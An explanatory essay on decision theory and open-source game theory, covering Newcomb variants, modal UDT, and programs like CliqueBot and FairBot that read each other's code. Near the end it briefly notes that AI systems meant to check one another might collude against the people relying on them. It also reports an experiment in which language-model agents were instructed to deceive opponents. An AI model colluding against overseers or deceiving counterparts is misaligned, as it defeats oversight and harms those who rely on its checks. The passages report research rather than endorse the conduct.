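| The output for the input received, including forecasts of it | Newcomb's problem | Timeless decision theory |
| The whole policy | Counterfactual mugging | Updateless decision theory |
| The code | The two-line world above | None |

Transparent Newcomb belongs with counterfactual mugging, because its payoff can depend on an input that never arrives.

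Yudkowsky argues that no agent can do better than a causal decision theorist on action-determined problems. The claim has to be restricted to problems with finitely many choices. In Satan's Apple, Eve is offered infinitely many pieces of an apple, and causal decision theory gets her expelled from Eden even though the payoff depends only on which pieces she accepts. For decision-determined problems, Yudkowsky constructs an agent called Gloria, who knows what each choice leads to and picks the one with the highest expected payoff. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers $101,000, so Gloria takes one box. No agent can do better than Gloria because she is defined to make the best choice, and Yudkowsky says this doesn't show that she is rational.

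A fair problem can still be hard for an agent that learns by trial and error. In a 2021 paper, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study reinforcement learning in which rewards may depend on the learner's policy as well as its act. They show that a common type of learner, which estimates the value of each act, can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy, one that chooses only acts that are optimal given that policy. One-boxing in Newcomb's problem isn't ratifiable, because if the learner's policy is to take one box, box B is full and taking both would earn $1,000 more.

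### A dollar for a prime number

Suppose that an agent gets a dollar if and only if its source code, read as one long number, is prime. One side in the dispute about world programs gave this as an example of a stupid problem, but the other saw no harm in it. A decision theory can consider the problem and correctly conclude that every act leads to the same outcome. (Or it might conclude, one of them joked, that hopping on the right foot makes it slightly more likely that its creators wrote a prime program.)

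The lamp controllers show how little this has to do with choosing. The text of `by_sum` ends with the letter x, which computers store as 120, so the program is even when read as a number whose lowest digit is its last character. It therefore isn't prime and gets no dollar, whatever it does with the lamp. Its owner could make the whole text prime without changing the policy, by adding a comment at the end and altering it, probably no more than a few hundred times.

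The designer therefore has a decision to make in the prime-number problem, as does an agent that can edit its own code. For any other agent, the problem depends on a fact about the agent that it can't change by choosing, like its genotype.

### Simulating one theory, whoever is playing

In 2012, a forum user called drnickbone proposed problems that look fair but in which timeless decision theory does worse than its rivals. In one, before the player enters, Omega simulates an agent who follows timeless decision theory and faces the same problem. Omega puts the million in box B if the simulated agent takes only that box. The player knows all this when choosing. In the program below, `timeless()` is the simulated agent.

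```python
def world(agent):
    box_b = 1000000 if timeless() == "one box" else 0
    if agent() == "one box":
        return box_b
    return box_b + 1000
```

A player who follows timeless decision theory reasons as in Newcomb's problem. Her choice and the simulated agent's are outputs of the same computation, so she expects $1,000,000 from taking one box and $1,000 from taking both, and she takes one. A causal decision theorist can work out that the simulated agent took one box. He takes both and gets $1,001,000. If box A held nearly $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, he would get almost twice as much as she does.

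This problem works like the casino's first machine, which ran Alice's code for every player. For players who use some other theory, `timeless()` is fixed whatever they choose, so the payoff depends only on their act. For them, the problem is action-determined as well as decision-determined by Yudkowsky's definitions.

A problem is extensional if two agents who do the same thing always get the same payoff. This problem is also extensional, though less obviously, for players who follow timeless decision theory. Everyone who takes one box gets $1,000,000, whatever her theory, and a follower of timeless decision theory never takes both, so no two agents do the same thing and get different payoffs. But she and the causal decision theorist still disagree about what she would have earned by taking both boxes. Agreeing on which payoffs go with which acts doesn't settle what an agent should suppose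 about the act she doesn't perform.

One commenter compared the problem to a plainly unfair one, in which Omega leaves box B empty for anyone who follows timeless decision theory. He imagined a player whose theory differs only in some trivial way that stops Omega from recognising it, and thought this player would take both boxes and win. Another commenter replied that what Omega recognises is irrelevant, because timeless decision theorists look for computations logically equivalent to their own. On this view, the player would recognise the equivalence despite the trivial difference and take one box.

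Another reader pointed out that the player wouldn't do better by rewriting herself as a causal decision theorist, because the simulated agent would do the same and take both boxes, leaving $1,000 for the real player. She can't get more than $1,000,000 by any choice she shares with the simulation. That explains why she takes one box, but the causal decision theorist still leaves with more money.

In drnickbone's other problem, the player may take only one of ten boxes. Omega works out which box a follower of timeless decision theory is least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box in a tie, and puts $1,000,000 in it. The follower's best strategy is to pick each box with equal probability. The boxes then tie, so the money is in box 1, and she finds it 10% of the time. Anyone else can follow this reasoning and take box 1.

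A commenter suggested giving each follower of the theory a random bit in her source code, so that those with a 0 take box 1 and those with a 1 take box 2. The real player wins if Omega simulates an agent with the opposite bit, which raises her chance of winning to one half. But the bit is really an input, and the trick fails if Omega simulates both kinds of agent, because they take boxes 1 and 2 and Omega then puts the money in box 3.

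### Extensional problems in provability logic

Drnickbone's examples suggest that every theory may fail some fair problem. Benja Fallenstein proved a version of this in provability logic, where formulas can express that Peano arithmetic proves a statement. In this setting, a decision problem consists of a formula for each outcome, which is true when that outcome occurs, with a placeholder for the agent. A decision theory consists of a formula for each act, with a placeholder for the world. The theory can refer to the world only through what is provable about it, because an agent that ran the whole world would also have to run itself.

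Let P(*a*) be the outcome for agent *a*, and let *a* ↔ *b* mean that agents *a* and *b* perform the same act. A problem is extensional if

(*a* ↔ *b*) → (P(*a*) ↔ P(*b*)),

and provably extensional if the logic proves this formula. The agents have no inputs, so there is no difference here between an act and a policy. One easy way to meet the condition is to write a world that runs the agent but never asks what is provable about it.

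For any theory T, Fallenstein constructs an "evil" problem. The world first computes what T does in this same problem. Agents who do the same as T get the second-best outcome, and everyone else gets the best. The problem is provably extensional, but T can never get the best outcome. A program that always performs the other act gets it without any reasoning.

One reader objected that a reasoning rival must first calculate T's choice, so it has to think for longer than T does and wins only because it knows something T doesn't. This seems a good reason not to call the rival wiser, but it doesn't restore the hope of finding a theory that does best on every fair problem.

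Fallenstein's positive result concerns modal UDT, Slepnev's version of updateless decision theory in this logic. Like Soares and Fallenstein's procedure, it searches for proofs from the best outcome down, and it performs a default act if it finds none. For every provably extensional problem, there is a true axiom that lets modal UDT get the best outcome any agent could get. The proof has three steps:

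1. In an extensional problem, each act leads to one outcome, so there is a true table of acts and outcomes. Take this table as the new axiom.
2. The agent can now prove that the best act leads to the best outcome.
3. It can't be diverted by a proof that some act leads to something even better. It would perform that act, and since its axioms are true it would get an outcome that no agent can get.

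This looks like cheating, because the axiom gives the agent the payoffs. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* gives a stronger theorem. Modal UDT does at least as well as any rival theory in this logic if modal UDT's axioms are strong enough to prove what the rival does and what outcome it gets. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that the axiom doesn't need to refer to the problem. It can be a statement that arithmetic is consistent, though how strong a statement is needed depends on the problem.

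Every provably extensional problem, including the evil ones, has a version of modal UDT that does best on it, but no version does best on all of them. Modal UDT with weak axioms fails its own evil problem, but a version with stronger axioms can work out what the weak version does and perform the other act. The stronger version has an evil problem too, which an even stronger one can solve. The general result, like the guarantee for Soares and Fallenstein's procedure, assumes that the agent can always tell whether a proof exists.

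### Predictors who rely on proofs

Patrick LaVictoire found that the result fails if the world contains a predictor who acts on proofs about the agent. In his example, an agent can do *a* or *b*. It gets the good outcome in one world if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it does *a*, and in another if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it does *b*. A program that always does *a* wins in the first world, and a program that always does *b* wins in the second, but no theory in this logic wins in both.

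If some theory did, Peano arithmetic would prove that the theory chooses *a* in the first world and *b* in the second. But the theory responds only to what is provable, so if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, everything would be provable and the theory would choose the same act in both worlds. Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional too. It could therefore prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of this kind.

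LaVictoire's worlds aren't extensional. An agent that does *a* if arithmetic is consistent and *b* otherwise will do *a*, just like a program that always does *a*. But Peano arithmetic can't prove that this agent does *a*, so the agent gets the bad outcome in the first world. The predictor rewards an act without singling out any agent, but it can verify that act only for some programs, as one might expect of any real predictor.

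According to a comment on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT*, giving the predictor stronger axioms removes this obstacle. PA+1 is Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent, PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on. If the predictor uses PA+100, an agent can win in both worlds by doing one thing if its proof search succeeds and another if it fails. But the post shows that a predictor with much stronger axioms than the agent's may still be unable to predict the agent. Even when the predictor can predict the agent, modal UDT sometimes does worse than a program that always performs the same act.

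Fallenstein also found a problem whose payoffs are defined in terms of provability. One act always gives the second-best outcome. The other gives the best outcome, unless it is provable that the agent won't perform it, in which case it gives the worst. If an agent does perform the second act, there is no proof that it won't, because Peano arithmetic doesn't prove falsehoods. The payoff therefore depends only on the act, so the problem is extensional. But Peano arithmetic can't prove this, because it can't establish that its own theorems are true. Modal UDT with those axioms instead proves that the second act would lead to the worst outcome, and chooses the first.

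### Is fairness rigged?

A causal decision theorist may suspect that fairness is being defined to make the favoured theory win. Yudkowsky starts with a definition under which no theory can beat hers, then widens it to include Newcomb's problem. People widened it again once they took counterfactual mugging seriously. She could reasonably ask why it should still exclude problems that depend on an agent's source code.

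The usual reply is that a decision theory can advise an agent only about what the agent's answer affects. The theory returns an output or a policy, and if the payoff depends on something else, no other answer would have helped. This is a good reason to exclude the prime-number problem. It doesn't help to decide between acts and policies, because causal decision theorists think an agent's answer can no more affect the predictor's forecast, or a box filled an hour ago, than it can affect whether a number is prime.

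Yudkowsky also argues that a theory built for the wider class of problems does no worse on the narrower one. His reasons are that every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, and that someone who takes forecasts into account will choose as before when there are none. This is mostly right, but drnickbone's first problem is a counterexample. The payoff there depends only on the player's act, yet the causal decision theorist leaves with $1,000 more than the follower of timeless decision theory.

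The better argument is that people do predict one another. In Yudkowsky's version of Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver spends $20 on food and petrol to rescue a traveller from the desert, who may pay him $100 once they reach town. The driver is selfish and has no wish to reward irrationality. He only wants to rescue travellers who will pay, and calling his behaviour unfair doesn't help a traveller get rescued.

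The predictor doesn't need to be very accurate, either. With Newcomb's payoffs, one-boxing has the higher expected value for a follower of timeless decision theory once the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. At 50.01%, taking both boxes is still better by $800. Yudkowsky argues that the causal calculation is slightly wrong even then, and that the error could matter in problems where the agent chooses an amount instead of choosing between one box and both.

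A causal decision theorist can answer that drivers usually go by reputation. If this driver looks his passengers up online, she has an ordinary reason to pay, because paying will help her with future drivers. Yudkowsky accepts this but says it is a complete answer only if drivers judge her solely by her past acts. Reputation also gives her no reason to pay the last driver she will ever meet. If that driver knows this, he won't stop for her, so she has no reason to pay the one before him, and so on back to the first.

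I think the causal decision theorist is right that the definition can't be used as a neutral test, since each side can choose a class of problems on which it wins. One of drnickbone's readers thought it more useful to ask which problems agents are likely to meet than to try to separate fair problems from unfair ones. By that standard, we should judge decision theories on problems that involve predictions of what people will do, rather than on problems that give bonuses for prime source code.

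### Drivers who notice how people think

Some of the excluded problems return under the same standard. Yudkowsky concedes that the hitchhiker problem isn't purely decision-determined in real life. Some people may blush more than others because of how they reason, and some sincerely believe they will pay and then don't. A traveller might wish for a mind that deceived itself in this way, though a sensible driver would then ignore the traveller's beliefs and look for other signs. Gloria can only answer "not applicable" when faced with an actual driver. Yudkowsky calls such problems decision-contaminated, because what the traveller would do still influences the driver, along with other things.

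Suppose two travellers would both pay the driver. One keeps her promises without thinking, and the other hesitates because she works out each time whether paying is the best policy. The driver has learned that people who hesitate often cheat, so he takes the first and leaves the second. Both travellers have the same policy about paying, so a theory that evaluates only that policy can't explain why he left the second.

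If she can control her hesitation, it counts as one of her outputs. Her policy then includes how promptly she answers as well as whether she pays, and the theory can recommend answering promptly. If she can't control it, no decision she makes in the desert will get her the ride. Someone would have had to change how she reasons before she got there.

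## What changes when agents can read each other's source code?

The driver in the desert can judge how a traveller thinks only by signs such as her hesitation. In a program game, by contrast, each player submits a computer program that takes the other program's source code as input and returns an act. The two acts determine the payoffs.

Most of the literature uses the prisoner's dilemma. These payoffs, with the row player's first, come from Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022):

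| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player one point more than cooperating, whatever the other player does. So if the players choose acts directly, each does best to defect, and they get 1 point each.

### A program that recognises its own text

John von Neumann observed that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) applies this to games. Both players submit a program that compares the two files, cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls this program CliqueBot.

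```python
def clique_bot(other):
    if other == MY_TEXT:
        return "cooperate"
    return "defect"
```

`MY_TEXT` stands for the program's own text, which a program can reconstruct using a trick that programmers call a quine.

If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If one switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching alone, so the pair is a program equilibrium, that is, a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the players choose programs. R. Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had each described such a program in the 1980s.

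The players don't need an unusual decision theory for this. Because each program reads the other, a player's choice of program causes the other program's output, so a causal decision theorist would also stay with CliqueBot. However, *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) points out that mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other can do no better than to submit one that always defects too.

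Tennenholtz also proves a general theorem about which payoffs are possible. A player's threat point is the lowest payoff the others can hold her to if she responds to them as well as she can. In the prisoner's dilemma, it is 1. A combination of payoffs can result from a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

- The players could get those payoffs by each following some strategy, possibly a random one, independently of the others.
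- Nobody gets less than her threat point.

To prove this, Tennenholtz writes a single program that lists everyone's agreed strategy and a punishment for each player who might deviate. Everyone submits it. If one player's text differs, the other programs carry out the punishment that holds her to her threat point.

The theorem allows some unequal outcomes. If the first player cooperates with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*, the first expects 1 + 3*q* − *p* points and the second expects 1 + 3*p* − *q*. If the first always cooperates and the second cooperates half of the time, they expect 1.5 and 3.5 points. Both numbers are above 1, so some program equilibrium supports this outcome, as one does the equal outcome, and the theorem doesn't determine which the players will reach.

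Comparing the programs' texts also verifies that a player randomises as agreed. The second player can't secretly cooperate only 40% of the time, because she would have to change her program, and the comparison would reveal the change.

### A comment is enough to break it

Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that CliqueBot is fragile because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself. It defects against a copy with an added comment, and Python and C++ versions defect against each other. A programmer could give CliqueBot a list of approved texts, but she would have to decide in advance which programs deserve cooperation. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of CliqueBots to a war between incompatible cliques.

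Adding a comment to CliqueBot changes the function it computes if the new version compares opponents with its own new text, because it then accepts a different program. If the new version still compares opponents with the original text, it computes the same function as CliqueBot. CliqueBot defects against both versions, but the second one cooperates with CliqueBot and gets 0, whereas CliqueBot gets 3 against itself by following the same policy.

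### Cooperation by proof

FairBot cooperates if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates with it. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, and defects against DefectBot, which always defects. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

When FairBot plays against itself, both copies cooperate, as Slepnev first proved. Each copy cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does, so it looks as if both will search in vain and then defect. Critch reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, and all of them got the answer wrong at first.

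Barasz and colleagues give a version of the argument that works even if the two FairBots have different code. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable.
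3. So if "A and B" is provable, "A and B" is true. Peano arithmetic can prove this conditional, because it follows from the two programs' code.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic therefore proves "A and B".
5. Both searches succeed, and both programs cooperate.

Slepnev's spurious proofs also arose from Löb's theorem, but here the theorem helps the players. The two programs cooperate because each searches for a proof that the other cooperates. If each instead searched for a proof that the other defects, and cooperated unless it found one, the same five steps would prove that both defect.

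Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages, because the argument doesn't require their source code to match. They can even search for proofs in different formal systems, if those systems have enough in common.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 3, though it could get 4 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues prefer PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against CooperateBot. It uses PA+1 for the second proof, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, because PA alone is not enough to prove that FairBot defects against anything. If PA were inconsistent, every statement would be provable in it, and FairBot would always cooperate.

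The authors respond to the worry that exploiting CooperateBot is unkind by arguing that many things in the world could count as a CooperateBot. Their example is a person with a cold who is deciding whether to go out. The virus could have mutated and put him in hospital, but it didn't, so he is formally in a prisoner's dilemma with a virus that has cooperated. Nobody thinks this obliges him to let it infect his friends.

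### FairBot with a limit on its search

FairBot as described so far can't be run, because no program can always tell whether a proof exists. Critch's version, FairBot*ₖ*, searches only for proofs of fewer than *k* characters. If *k* is too small, it finds no proof and defects even against CooperateBot.

Two such programs can cooperate without the first having to prove that the second proves that the first proves something, and so on, until the proof becomes too long. Critch shows this by proving a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*. Suppose the formal system proves, for every *k*, that if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. If *f* grows fast enough, the system also proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold.

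For FairBot*ₖ*, let *p*(*k*) be the statement that it cooperates with itself. The required conditional follows from its code, so it cooperates with itself if *k* is large enough, without writing out the endless chain of proofs about proofs. A short proof can refer to much longer ones, since even a limit of 10¹⁰⁰ characters takes only 333 binary digits to write.

The result also covers two different programs, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will cooperate and searches further when its opponent's code is longer. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked a framework for such programs in Lean, a system that verifies proofs mechanically.

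Critch concludes that causal decision theory can't adequately describe these games. A FairBot benefits from cooperating because its opponent reads its code before FairBot returns an output. Judged only by what it would cause at the last moment, defecting would gain the program a point. The player who submitted FairBot doesn't face this problem, because she chose it before either program ran, and ordinary causal reasoning supports her choice. The program is in the position of the agent in Newcomb's problem, and the player is in the position of that agent's designer.

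### Cooperation by simulation

Proving things about an opponent may be impractical if it is, for example, a large neural network. It would be simpler to run the opponent and copy what it does, but two programs doing this would simulate each other forever. Oesterheld's program, from *Robust program equilibrium* (2018), avoids this because, with a small probability *e*, it cooperates without simulating the opponent.

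```python
def simulating_bot(other):
    if random() < e:
        return "cooperate"
    return run(other, MY_TEXT)
```

Suppose that two copies play with *e* = 0.1. With probability 0.1, the first cooperates immediately. Otherwise it simulates the second, which follows the same rule, and so on. The chain of simulations reaches length *n* with probability 0.9ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. It contains nine simulations on average and reaches 50 in only about one game in 200. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each of the others copies the one it simulated, so the first program always cooperates.

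Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. In the program game, a simulation takes the place of the previous round.

A player who submits DefectBot against this program gets 4 with probability *e* and 1 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 1 + 3*e*. This is no better than the 3 she gets from cooperating as long as *e* is at most 2/3. A smaller *e* makes the program harder to exploit but the chains longer. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* mentions the potentially long run times as a weakness.

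The simulating program also cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates if it can prove that the simulating program cooperates with it. The simulating program then cooperates too, whether it stops at once or copies FairBot. So if it is provable that the simulating program cooperates, then it does cooperate, and Löb's theorem applies again.

Oesterheld shows that FairBot, PrudentBot and the simulating program all cooperate with one another and with a fourth program, which cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. PrudentBot needs a small change so that it accepts a proof that its opponent *probably* defects against DefectBot, because the simulating program cooperates with DefectBot with probability *e*. CliqueBot and these programs defect against each other, except that the simulating program occasionally cooperates unconditionally.

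### Programs as inputs

Each of these programs still computes a function from inputs to outputs, but the inputs are now the texts of other programs. A policy therefore has to assign an act to every text an opponent might submit, and it can assign different acts to two programs that compute the same function.

| Program | What it uses | Does it treat programs with the same function alike? |
|---|---|---|
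| CliqueBot | The opponent's text | No |
| FairBot | What it can prove about the opponent's act | Yes, if arithmetic proves that they act alike |
| Simulating program | The opponent's act in a simulation | Yes |

CliqueBot thus applies the strictest criterion for following the same decision procedure, which is identical code.

The entry for FairBot comes from a theorem of Barasz and colleagues about "modal agents". A modal agent's action depends only on what can be proved about how its opponent acts towards it and towards certain simpler agents. They showed that if Peano arithmetic proves that two programs act alike towards everyone, every modal agent treats those programs alike. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot isn't.

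Like LaVictoire's predictor, FairBot can't prove what a program will do when that depends on whether arithmetic is consistent. So it defects against a program that cooperates if arithmetic is consistent, even though that program acts just like CooperateBot. FairBot's choice therefore depends on what it can prove about the other program's behaviour.

Even a program that respects behaviour can meet an opponent that doesn't. Barasz and colleagues describe JustBot, which cooperates if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same condition, so the two programs return the same act against every opponent. An opponent could, however, cooperate only with the exact text of FairBot. Both programs would cooperate with that opponent, but FairBot would get 3 and JustBot would get 0.

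In a program game, a player's policy doesn't determine her payoff by itself. A theory that chooses the best policy might recommend the one that FairBot and JustBot share, but she would still have to choose which program to submit. If she expects only opponents that simulate her program or prove things about it, the choice hardly matters, as long as her program isn't too hard to analyse. But her payoff against a CliqueBot could be 3 or 1 depending on exactly how her code is written.

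No program does best against every opponent, just as none does best in every world, because someone can always design an opponent or a world that penalizes its exact text. Excluding opponents that respond to exact text doesn't solve the problem. For any two modal agents that treat some modal opponent differently, there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. For example, TrollBot cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues doubt that a TrollBot would arise naturally, and would settle for a program that does well against more likely opponents.

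### Three players and three pirates

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows that with three players the simulating program may never finish running, because each program has to simulate two others. With *e* = 0.1, each simulation starts 1.8 new ones on average. For *e* below one half, the process ends with probability at most *e*/(1 − *e*), which is 1/9 here.

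Simulating one randomly chosen opponent works in a three-player prisoner's dilemma, where a program can punish everyone by defecting. It fails if the program has to punish only the player who defected first. If the first player's program simulates the second and finds it defecting, the simulation doesn't show whether the second player defected first or is punishing the third.

Cooper and colleagues solve this with a sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below *e*. If the count is zero, it acts at once. Otherwise it simulates all the programs, itself included, several times, each time removing some numbers from the start of the sequence. The simulated programs get lower counts, so the simulations eventually stop, and the program can use the record to identify which program defected first. The number of simulations grows very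 fast with the count, but most are duplicates. If the programs store and reuse results, the expected running time is finite.

If all the programs share one sequence, they can support any payoffs the players could get by coordinating their acts, as long as each player gets more than her threat point. Without a shared sequence, they can't support all of these payoffs, as an example with three pirates shows. The pirates have 30 gold pieces to divide, and each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer.

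- If all three cooperate, they get 10 each.
- A pirate who defects while the others cooperate gets 14, and the others get nothing.
- If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, whatever the third does.
- A single lawyer can't stop a defector.

Tennenholtz's method makes it an equilibrium for all three pirates to cooperate. If one submits a different text, the other two notice and hire lawyers, so she gets 9 instead of 10.

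Suppose the pirates' programs follow Cooper and colleagues' method, each with its own random sequence. The first pirate switches to a program that defects with probability 3/4, using a random number that stays the same throughout its opponents' simulations. Each opponent therefore detects the deviation with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other. If they respond by hiring lawyers, both do so in at most 9/16 of cases, and the first pirate averages at least 10.75 gold pieces. If they respond by defecting, she averages at least about 10.66. She gains either way, so cooperation isn't an equilibrium.

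Cooper and colleagues prove that this failure is general. Without shared randomness, and under a mild condition about halting, programs that only run each other's code, without reading it, can't keep all three pirates cooperating. Simulating an opponent yields one random sample of its behaviour, whereas reading its text lets a program check the whole strategy, including its probabilities. Relying on text makes CliqueBot fragile, but here reading the text allows an agreement that simulation can't support.

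The gap doesn't appear in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's act. In these games, programs that use simulation can support every payoff above the threat points even without shared randomness. The prisoner's dilemma at the start of this section is such a game, as the formula 1 + 3*q* − *p* shows.

### When agents see only part of the code

Duclaux and colleagues study games in which each program receives a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might have submitted, rather than the opponent's text. This is an ordinary program game if the distribution always identifies the right program, and the original prisoner's dilemma if it reveals nothing. In their experiments, more information increased both the cooperation that equilibria could sustain and the cooperation that emerged from a model of evolution in which programs with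 above-average payoffs become more common. Duclaux and colleagues don't consider this entirely good, because AI systems that are supposed to check one another might cooperate against the people relying on them.

In this framework, how a program is written can affect an opponent's response only if the information the opponent receives reveals it. If two programs produce the same distribution over that information, even a CliqueBot would have to treat them alike. A player whose opponents can only query her program as a black box could therefore ignore how she writes it, as long as its answers stay the same.

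Language models can now write programs for such games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write Python programs that received each other's code. The programs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and each can gain one point by taking a coin that makes the other lose two. Each of the ten runs had ten stages. At each stage, the agents could read their opponent's previous program and rewrite their own, and the new programs then played ten rounds.

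The researchers told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they used feints, but they didn't score much more than their opponents. This is limited evidence that deception gains an agent little when opponents can read its code, since the results come from one model and short games.

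Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also tested how well language models predict a program's behaviour from its text. They showed the models 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88.0% of the time when they removed comments and replaced the strategies' names, and 84.2% when they scrambled every name in the code. Other models depended more on the names. Qwen 2.5 Coder's accuracy without step-by-step reasoning fell from 66.4% to 49.8% with every name scrambled.

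Scrambling the names doesn't change what a program does, so the correct answers were the same in both tests. Newer models may be less sensitive to names. But an agent that relied on forecasts like Qwen's could cooperate with one program and defect against another that computes the same function, even if its designer wanted it to respond only to behaviour.

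## Can it matter how an agent reaches its output?

CliqueBot can treat two programs with the same policy differently because it compares their source code with its own. A predictor that is designed only to forecast what the agent will do can also treat such programs differently, because some programs are much harder to analyse than others.

Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem searches every proof of up to a million symbols. It puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if it finds a proof that the agent will take only that box. Here are two possible agents:

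```python
def quick():
    return "one box"

def slow():
    result = long_simulation()
    return "one box" if result > 0 else "both boxes"
```

`long_simulation` runs for a billion steps and returns 7, so both programs take one box. Neither receives an input, so they also have the same policy. The predictor easily finds a proof that `quick` takes one box. For `slow`, it must prove that the simulation returns a positive number, and the obvious proof lists the contents of the computer's memory after every step. After *N* steps, a program may have filled *N* squares of memory, so a record of the whole run takes roughly *N*² symbols, according to a comment on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*. A limit of a million symbols therefore covers runs of about a thousand steps, while the record for `slow` would take about 10¹⁸ symbols. Unless the simulation has a shortcut, the predictor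 finds no proof and leaves the box empty, so `slow` gets nothing while `quick` gets $1,000,000.

This is probably the strongest case for describing an agent as source code. The predictor would have filled the box if it could have checked the output of `slow`, so it isn't hostile to `slow`. A functional decision theorist could call the problem unfair because the payoff depends on more than behaviour, but any predictor with limited time will have the same trouble checking outputs.

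Hardly anyone would write `slow` on purpose. However, an agent that thinks as hard as it can before every decision may resemble it.

### When the agent can simulate the predictor

Slepnev published "Agent simulates predictor" in 2011 and credited the problem to Drescher. The predictor doesn't run the agent's code. It relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and computing power. The agent follows updateless decision theory and can simulate the predictor completely. It decides as follows:

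1. It simulates the predictor and finds out whether box B is full.
2. Having calculated the forecast, it gives that forecast a probability of 1 whichever act it is considering.
3. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more than taking one, so it takes both.

The predictor can foresee this without running its own simulation, because it only has to know that the agent will work out the forecast and then take both boxes. So it leaves box B empty. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent leaves with $1,000. An agent with too little computing power to simulate the predictor could still treat the forecast as depending on its choice, take one box, and get $1,000,000.

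Updateless decision theory avoids this loss in transparent Newcomb because the contents of the box arrive as an input, which UDT1.1 ignores when it chooses a policy. But it uses whatever it can work out from the code of the world, and here that includes the forecast. Slepnev thought the problem was that the existing formal versions of the theory gave the agent no way to stop thinking. Such an agent can't prove that taking one box coincides with a forecast of one box, because it doesn't know that it will use only a small part of its computing power.

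*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives two formal models. In the one where the agent loses, it searches all proofs in Peano arithmetic from the best payoff down, like modal UDT. The predictor searches only proofs up to a certain length, but it uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true. So the agent has more computing power, and the predictor has stronger axioms. The predictor can then establish what the agent will do by considering two cases:

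- Suppose the predictor fills the box. Peano arithmetic can prove this by following the predictor's limited search step by step. The agent therefore finds a proof that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, and takes both.
- Suppose the predictor leaves the box empty. Peano arithmetic can prove this too. The agent finds no proof of a larger prize, then finds a proof that taking both boxes leads to $1,000, and takes both.

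Both arguments are short in ZFC, so the predictor finds a proof that the agent takes both boxes.

In the other model, the agent uses ZFC and has a limit on its search, while the predictor uses Peano arithmetic and has no limit. The agent's search is now short enough for the predictor to follow to the end, and the agent has grounds to trust the predictor's proofs. ZFC therefore proves that the agent takes one box if and only if Peano arithmetic proves that it does. From this the agent can prove that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, so it takes one box, and the predictor fills that box.

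One commenter suggests that the losing agent might be right to take both boxes, since it can't prove from its axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent. The commenter still finds it worrying that the agent proves that taking one box would get it $0, but not that doing so would get it $1,000,000.

### Is the forecast just a fixed fact?

Nesov compared this sort of predictor to a rock with "both boxes" written on it. The rock doesn't depend on the agent's decision, so the agent should take both boxes. On his view, the agent loses only because the person who stated the problem chose that rock instead of one with "one box" written on it.

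Drescher accepted that the forecast doesn't depend on the decision in updateless decision theory's sense, but asked whether that is the right sense of dependence for making decisions. A later reply was that the predictor makes its forecast by reasoning about this agent, so it isn't a rock.

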